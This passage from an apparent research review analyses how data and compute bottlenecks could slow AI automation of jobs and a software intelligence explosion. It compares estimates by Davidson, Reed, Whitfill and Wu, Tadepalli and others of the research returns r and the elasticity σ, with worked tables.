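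Firms in a market also collect the wrong mix of data, because each one decides what to produce without considering how much its data will help others. When σ is at or below 1/η, a planner who considered this would at first send more capital than the market does to tasks with little data. Selling data could correct some of this, but the model doesn't include a market for it.

The optimistic result about full automation depends on the assumption that every unit of work produces a unit of usable data. A self-driving car comes close to this because it records every trip, but a manager who settles a dispute in a corridor produces no data. If no one records a task, the data on it doesn't grow, and the argument that AI must eventually automate it fails. How soon AI automates the wider economy therefore depends on how quickly someone can record the work that people do.

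### Davidson's estimate of months

Davidson's answer, which Forethought published in September 2026, concerns the period after a software intelligence explosion, when AI would be superhuman at AI research but would know little about most jobs. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience for each job. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

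Three hundred years is much more than any person gets, so that looks like enough if AI can learn from data as efficiently as people do. That premise matters most, and today's models are far less efficient. Transformer compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly.

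Davidson argues that an intelligence explosion would fix this. Efficient learning is possible, since human brains do it. AI researchers could look for it in better training algorithms, models that learn while they work, synthetic data built from a few real examples, or an entirely new approach. Davidson is unsure whether better training algorithms alone would be enough, but expects some combination of these to succeed.

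An efficient learning algorithm also has to work outside the data centre. Davidson distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Developers could improve a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then check whether it also quickly learns to use accounting software or a government computer system. If it transfers across differences that large, Davidson sees little reason for it to fail on physical work.

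However, the 300 years of recordings run side by side, so none covers more than four months of any project. If lawsuits last two years, the AI sees the beginning of some cases and the end of others, but never how one lawyer's early decision turned out. Davidson also acknowledges that AI would take longer to learn skills specific to a single role, because it would have to shadow the one person who has them.

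### Reed's case for years

Tom Reed set out the opposing view four months earlier in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that efficient learning can't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. Most writing about a task describes it or gives advice rather than recording someone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. Reed compares learning other tasks from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and remarks that "there is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of startup funding).

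In Reed's TSMC example, the first round of training fails even with a camera on every employee, and developers then need time to learn how to use such data. Reed expects frictions like these to stretch an AI takeoff by several years. The example is mostly about automating AI research, but it also answers Davidson's possible reply that the cameras would create the missing records.

Failed attempts can add years to the wait. Suppose each round takes four months of recording and two months of training and testing. Two rounds fit into Davidson's year. If AI needs eight, the wait is four years, and hiring ten times as many people to record doesn't shorten it unless the larger sample reduces the number of rounds. When the results of the work take two years to appear, one round of learning from them takes more than two years.

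Reed's estimate depends on the premise that learning a job takes many rounds of trial and error, each of which has to wait for real-world results. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars as support. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars have taken decades because safety limited how fast engineers could try things and learn from them. The comparison is fair for work in which mistakes hurt people, but it applies less to bookkeeping, where AI could practice repeatedly on last year's accounts.

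Reed also doubts that AI inside a data centre could tell whether its learning algorithm had really improved, because it would be optimising for tests, which are imperfect substitutes for customers and voters. Reed notes that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench coding benchmark. But Davidson's plan requires a varied set of tasks with trustworthy scores and an algorithm that learns all of them quickly, so the AI wouldn't need to judge its own work in unfamiliar fields. Reed thinks only the real economy is varied enough. Neither has experimental evidence, though someone could run a small experiment today by tuning a learning method on digital tasks and testing it on recordings of a job that wasn't used in the tuning.

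Reed's most ambitious argument is that some data can't exist in advance. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers choose, and nobody can simulate those choices without knowing the buyers' preferences. That is true, but founders don't know those preferences either, so AI only has to cope with that ignorance as well as they do to automate their work. The argument is stronger against Reed's main target, which is the idea that AI could become vastly better than people at business without interacting with the world outside the data centre.

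### Whether companies would share their data

Both estimates also depend on whether AI developers can get access to firms' data. Many firms believe their data protects them from competitors, and Davidson acknowledges that AI vendors currently win customers by promising never to train on it. A commenter on willdepue's essay thinks large firms are right to refuse access, and says that many publishers who sold text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 regret it because they now value the data more highly.

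Davidson offers two ways around this. An AI company could pay the firm more than its expected future profits, since the trained AI would create value across the whole economy. Or it could train a private version that works only for that firm. The commenter similarly suggests a model that learns on the job and sends nothing back to its developer. A private version learns more slowly because it can't draw on other firms' experience. Each firm's AI would have its own stock of data, so automation would reach a large company with thousands of similar employees long before a small one.

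Davidson's final argument is that once one firm in an industry automates, competition soon forces the others to follow, so the estimate of a year covers only competitive industries. A hospital system or a tax authority has no rival to pressure it into automating, and employees who expect to lose their jobs may refuse to wear the cameras.

Davidson's estimate seems most plausible for work that thousands of people do in similar ways and that gives quick results, such as bookkeeping or customer support. Reed's seems more plausible for work that is dangerous, slow to give results or specific to one organisation. Davidson's year begins only after a software intelligence explosion, so a data shortage that slowed AI research would delay the automation of all other work, even bookkeeping.

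## How do several inputs change the speed of takeoff once AI does AI research?

Once AI can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. If this loop keeps speeding up, it becomes a software intelligence explosion. The simplest models of the loop have only one input, researchers. But experiments need compute and new models need data, and both may grow slowly while the number of AI researchers grows quickly. Depending on how the inputs combine, a shortage of compute or data could lengthen the explosion by a few months or prevent it.

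### The feedback loop with one input

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the loop with imaginary AIs that write research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

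The returns to software research, r, capture the same contest in one number. Let E be cumulative research effort and A software efficiency, both starting at 1. Since r is the number of doublings of A per doubling of E, A = E^r. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so effort grows at the rate

(dE/dt)/E = k·A/E = k·E^(r−1)

where k is a constant. If r is 1, the right side never changes and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as effort accumulates, and if r is below 1, it falls. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The next table starts with a doubling that takes one month.

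| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Software can improve a lot in the first year even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. No value of r can last forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

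Human research follows the same rule, so we can estimate r from the past. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that the loop explodes if algorithms have improved faster than their research inputs have grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r made this way, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for a class of logic-solving programs. They then allowed for gains that these estimates miss, and their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4.

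But computing power was also growing rapidly in those years, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from larger experiments. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r could be much lower if hardware were held constant.

### Experiment compute as a second input

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu add compute to the loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their research function is

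dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

K is compute for research, L is research labour and F is a CES function with elasticity σ. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, λ allows for duplicated effort, and θ is a constant. With labour as the only input, r equals λ/(1−φ). Once AI can replace human researchers, L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed. Whether progress explodes then depends on σ:

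- **σ above 1.** AI labour can take the place of compute, so the condition is still r > 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** Labour helps only in proportion to its weight. If γ is the weight on compute, the condition is r·(1−γ) > 1.
- **σ below 1.** Research effort levels off at a ceiling set by compute. Progress can explode only if φ is above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

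The condition on r is already hard to meet in the middle case, Cobb–Douglas, where the weight on compute equals its share of research spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of about two-thirds for that share. Labour then has a weight of one third, so r has to exceed 3, and most published estimates of r are lower.

An elasticity of substitution below 1 means that compute eventually caps research effort, but it doesn't rule out a software explosion before then. If the cap is a thousand times today's research effort, AI research done by AI can accelerate for a long time before compute limits it.

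### Two estimates of σ that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money will buy more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds. The estimate is the slope of a line relating compute per employee to relative prices, fitted to 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

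Measured this way, σ is 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that its share of research spending rose, as we would expect if compute and labor were substitutes.

The other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

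experiments = x·(research compute / training compute)

Here x accounts for what can be learned from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Frontier runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is effectively zero.

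We can't determine from the data which specification is right. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the level of the ratio wouldn't matter, but keeping it constant means that the number of frontier experiments never changes. The second regression also holds training compute fixed, so only headcount can vary. The −0.10 therefore shows only that headcount barely responded to relative prices after accounting for the size of training runs.

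The higher estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, which seems to understate this change. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

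### Davidson's reply on compute bottlenecks

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, answers critics who take σ from studies of labour and capital in the wider economy. One such estimate, for American manufacturing, is about 0.7. If compute is fixed and AI researchers are unlimited, the ceiling of the CES function is the maximum speed of software progress relative to today's. Davidson gives compute and labour equal weights. The last column uses a weight of two-thirds for compute instead.

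| σ | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, weight of two-thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could invent better algorithms, remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and optimise every part of the system. Few of these methods have a counterpart in a washing-machine factory. Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This estimate relies on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about a situation nobody has seen. If we agree that the maximum is at least 10 but give compute a weight of two-thirds, σ has to be at least 0.85.

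Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input to research grows. Whitfill and Wu's second specification rules this out by assuming that the same algorithms increase the effective compute of frontier training runs just as fast.

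The disagreement depends on how large an experiment has to be. Davidson notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can afford has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress would have slowed. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against σ close to zero, although the relevant compute belongs to a few leading companies, whose share of the world's total may have grown. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But small runs are a poor way to find methods whose benefits appear mainly at large scale.

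A commenter on Davidson's post also objected that to use a CES function, we have to assume how balanced the inputs are today. If the entire AI industry employed only one slow researcher, someone who assumed that this researcher and the industry's chips were in balance would calculate that billions of superintelligences could speed up progress only about fourfold, even though the real industry already moves much faster than that researcher could.

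The commenter adds that compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour has grown by only three or four. Companies still spend most of their budgets on compute. If compute and labour were strong complements, compute's share of spending would have become small as compute grew more plentiful relative to labour. Its large share fits a σ of 1 or more, unless new methods have raised the weight on compute.

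Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 0.83 and 1, he expects limited compute to have little effect until AI has multiplied research labour by about 100,000. That estimate also assumes equal weights, and with the lower ceilings in the last column of the table, compute would slow progress sooner.

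### Doing research tasks more cheaply, or doing more of them

Tadepalli argues that AI researchers can't be treated as just a quantity of labour, because no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much output a chip produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People do the remaining tasks. In this model, σ describes substitution between research tasks, and it is below 1 because the tasks are complements.

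As the technology level A rises, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−μ). The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ again allows for duplicated effort. An explosion requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

In the long run, how fast progress accelerates or slows depends on which improves more slowly, AI's efficiency or the range of tasks it can do. If efficiency rises quickly but AI learns new tasks slowly, research can go only as fast as people finish the tasks that only they can do. If AI learns every task but never runs more efficiently, developers have to spread the same chips over more work, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

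Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff grow, at about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli's estimate of the capability returns, 3.45, relies on more assumptions. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. A curve fitted to human completion times suggests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The fit uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the σ of 0.61 comes from *GATE* because no direct estimate exists.

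Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that the return to efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80% of the simulations.

Even the 1.07 depends on what we count. The four published rates of efficiency progress behind it range from 9% a year, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, to 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model. Including it in the research inputs whose growth we divide by would lower the efficiency returns to 0.80. The model also treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any human as only more efficient at that task, so it may leave out one of the main ways an explosion could happen.

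Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable answer with a different calibration. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. That is about 60% of the threshold, though they say the figure has been rising recently.

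Both calibrations hold hardware fixed. If better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, the feedback loop gets stronger. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes explosive within six years, even with bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. That is still much slower than a software-only explosion, which might take months.

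### A steady handicap and a growing one

A shortage of data can slow the loop without changing r. When r = 1.4, a thousandfold improvement takes 4.8 months. If a shortage of data makes every doubling take twice as long, the same improvement takes 9.6 months. Each doubling is still 18% shorter than the last, so progress still accelerates.

If the first doubling takes no longer than before but the handicap grows by 25% with each further doubling, each one takes 1.25 × 0.82, or about 1.03, times as long as the last. Progress then slows down, even though the shortage had no effect at first. Acceleration stops if the handicap grows by at least 2^(1−1/r) − 1 per doubling, which is about 22% at r = 1.4, 59% at r = 3, and only 5% at Tadepalli's value of 1.07.

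A production function shows where a growing handicap could come from. Let an AI's value as a researcher be a CES function of software S and data D, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Effort still produces software according to r, so S = E^r. If 1% better software makes the AI s% more useful, the loop accelerates only while r·s is above 1. With data fixed and σ below 1, s falls as software improves. The table shows how far software can improve before acceleration stops.

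| r with ample data | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 1.4 | 7.6-fold | About 25,000-fold |
| 3 | 38-fold | About 79 million-fold |

When r = 1.4, acceleration ends almost immediately under one plausible value of σ but continues for more than four orders of magnitude under another.

When σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets the long-run growth rate. If data grows as well, the effective r is therefore r times the number of data doublings per software doubling. Acceleration continues if data doubles at least 1/r times for each software doubling, which is 0.71 times at r = 1.4 and 0.33 times at r = 3. If data doubles as often as software, r is unchanged.

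Developers can't buy data fast enough to keep up with software during an explosion. Herbie Bradley's estimate implies that data spending doubles about every six months. If software doubles every month, that growth in data spending is far too slow unless r exceeds 6, so AI has to produce most of the new data itself or learn to need less of it.

The functional form used to combine data with software matters as much as data's growth rate. Under Cobb–Douglas, data's weight never changes, so freezing data would multiply r by a constant 0.95. That would lower r from 1.4 to 1.33, which is still high enough for an explosion. A forecaster can therefore give data its own growth rate and still get takeoff wrong by choosing the wrong functional form.

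In Tadepalli's model, the effect of a data shortage also depends on which kind of progress it slows. A shortage that stops AI from learning new research tasks would prevent an explosion only if it cut the capability returns by about 70%. A shortage that slows efficiency gains would need to cut the efficiency returns by only about 6%. So a mild shortage of the data that makes AI better and more efficient at familiar tasks could matter more than a severe shortage of data on unfamiliar tasks.

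### Davidson's case that the handicap stays equal

Davidson's September 2026 article for Forethought argues that data limits will slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Davidson would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. That estimate starts from the point when a company's AIs, without any human researchers, could make about as much research progress as its people could without recent AI. Data limits could significantly delay that point. Plenty of code is available for training, but much less material demonstrates good research judgement, and AI companies may have to build training environments for most parts of their own work.

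After that point, Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter much. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite supporting research, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data. In the CES model, such progress works like growth in D.

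Davidson takes two other problems more seriously:

- **Data above human quality.** Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor text and paying experts, which brings its quality closer to what the best people can produce. To go beyond that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or building harder tasks.
- **New techniques without a literature.** Today's AI understands transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a replacement, none of that material exists, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for it because current models need many examples. The AI may become a worse researcher for a while, just after its own discovery.

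Davidson replies to both that "the handicap is the same at every stage." Losing human experts as a source makes each improvement harder to reach by about the same amount, so every step might take 50% longer and still be shorter than the step before.

The conclusion follows from the premise, as the arithmetic for r = 1.4 shows. But the premise holds only if the supply of useful data keeps up with software, and several things could prevent that.

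High-quality data may take more compute to produce as AI becomes more capable. If AI makes better demonstrations by thinking for longer, each one takes more operations, and the number of chips is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the supply of demonstrations grows if each new one needs less than twice as many operations as before, and shrinks if it needs more. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the number of operations rises. Davidson points out that checking an answer is easier than finding it, and that human experts already build environments that teach skills beyond their own. This approach works best where a program can check the answers, and much AI research is code. It may work less well for judgements such as which research direction to pursue, where the result may take weeks of compute to appear.

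The lack of a literature could also get worse with each new technique. An AI learning its first new technique can still use human writing about transformers, since the new method probably shares much with the old one. By the fifth replacement, little of that writing may apply. The problem would then grow over several replacements and level off once human writing no longer applied at all. Acceleration could pause while the problem grew and resume later.

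Other effects would shrink the handicap. AI companies have complete access to their own research, so they can see where an AI fails and create training data to address that weakness. They would also work on algorithms that learn from fewer examples. If that work succeeds, an AI could eventually learn a new technique from a handful of papers as well as a person does, and lacking a literature would no longer be a disadvantage. Davidson expects this to happen late in the explosion, so it doesn't help with the early steps.

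Davidson also offers indirect evidence. In some fields, data has already come close to the best that humans can produce. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, passing that level probably has little effect. This is a sensible test, but Davidson says only that it is plausible that progress hasn't slowed.

The starting value of r may also be too high. Davidson accepts that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If a fraction of past software progress came from sources of data that won't keep growing during an explosion, r falls by the same fraction before any handicap applies. An r of 1.4 drops below 1 if that fraction exceeds 29%, and an r of 3 does so only above 67%. The fraction probably includes progress from purchased expert work, but not from better filtering.

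A limit of a factor of two on the delay therefore looks reasonable if r is well above 1 and AI can make most of its own training data. If r is close to 1, as in Tadepalli's calibration, progress slows down instead of accelerating even when the handicap grows by only a few percent at each step, and the delay can't be expressed as a fixed multiple.

### The concession about scale

Davidson also concedes that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some methods work better with more compute and data. That would halve r, which Davidson says could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion." If r falls from 1.4 to 0.7, a thousandfold improvement takes 4.5 years instead of 4.8 months, a far larger effect than that of a twofold data handicap.

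Davidson classes this as a compute bottleneck because it arises from fixed hardware, however much data is available. The label makes little difference to takeoff speed. If fixed compute halves an r of 2.4 and fixed data cuts the result by a fifth, r falls to 0.96, although neither shortage alone would bring it below 1.

The halving comes from studies of pretraining, in which the time for algorithmic efficiency to double rises from about 7 to 13 months when compute is held fixed. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms add that it is unclear how this applies to the future. Each new level of compute may make a new set of methods worthwhile. If an explosion began after companies had built much larger data centres, many improvements that nobody can exploit today might be available, and r could be higher than past data imply. Scale dependence also affects σ. If the advantage of new methods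 appears only in large runs, researchers need large experiments, and AI labour becomes a poorer substitute for compute.

### Experiments on research inputs

We can't determine σ for research from past spending, because prices, staff, compute and the size of training runs all changed together. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials that would vary the inputs separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign labour and compute budgets, or use AI labour as a cheaper substitute for extra researchers. They also suggest surveying research managers.

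The budget differences would have to be large, because σ barely affects output when the inputs are nearly balanced. Few companies could give a randomly chosen team ten times as many people, but companies could easily give it ten times as many AI agents.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, varied how much Anthropic's Opus 5.0 thought while directing machine-learning experiments. It used three levels of reasoning effort and a fourth setting in which the model couldn't sit idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. The model's score, expressed as a compute multiplier, rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings. Extra thinking therefore improves automated research, but this result is compatible with any elasticity of substitution (σ) above zero, since more of one input helps even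 when the inputs are complements. Estimating σ would also require varying the compute available for experiments, to see whether extra thinking helps less when that compute is scarce.

A trial lasting a few weeks would mostly measure how well teams cope with scarce compute using their current methods. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their work around scarce compute, perhaps within days, which would raise σ. A longer trial in which the agents can redesign the research process would test that claim better. Companies would also need to check whether the methods that low-compute teams discover still work in frontier training runs, because a team could otherwise look productive by finding many small improvements that disappear at scale.
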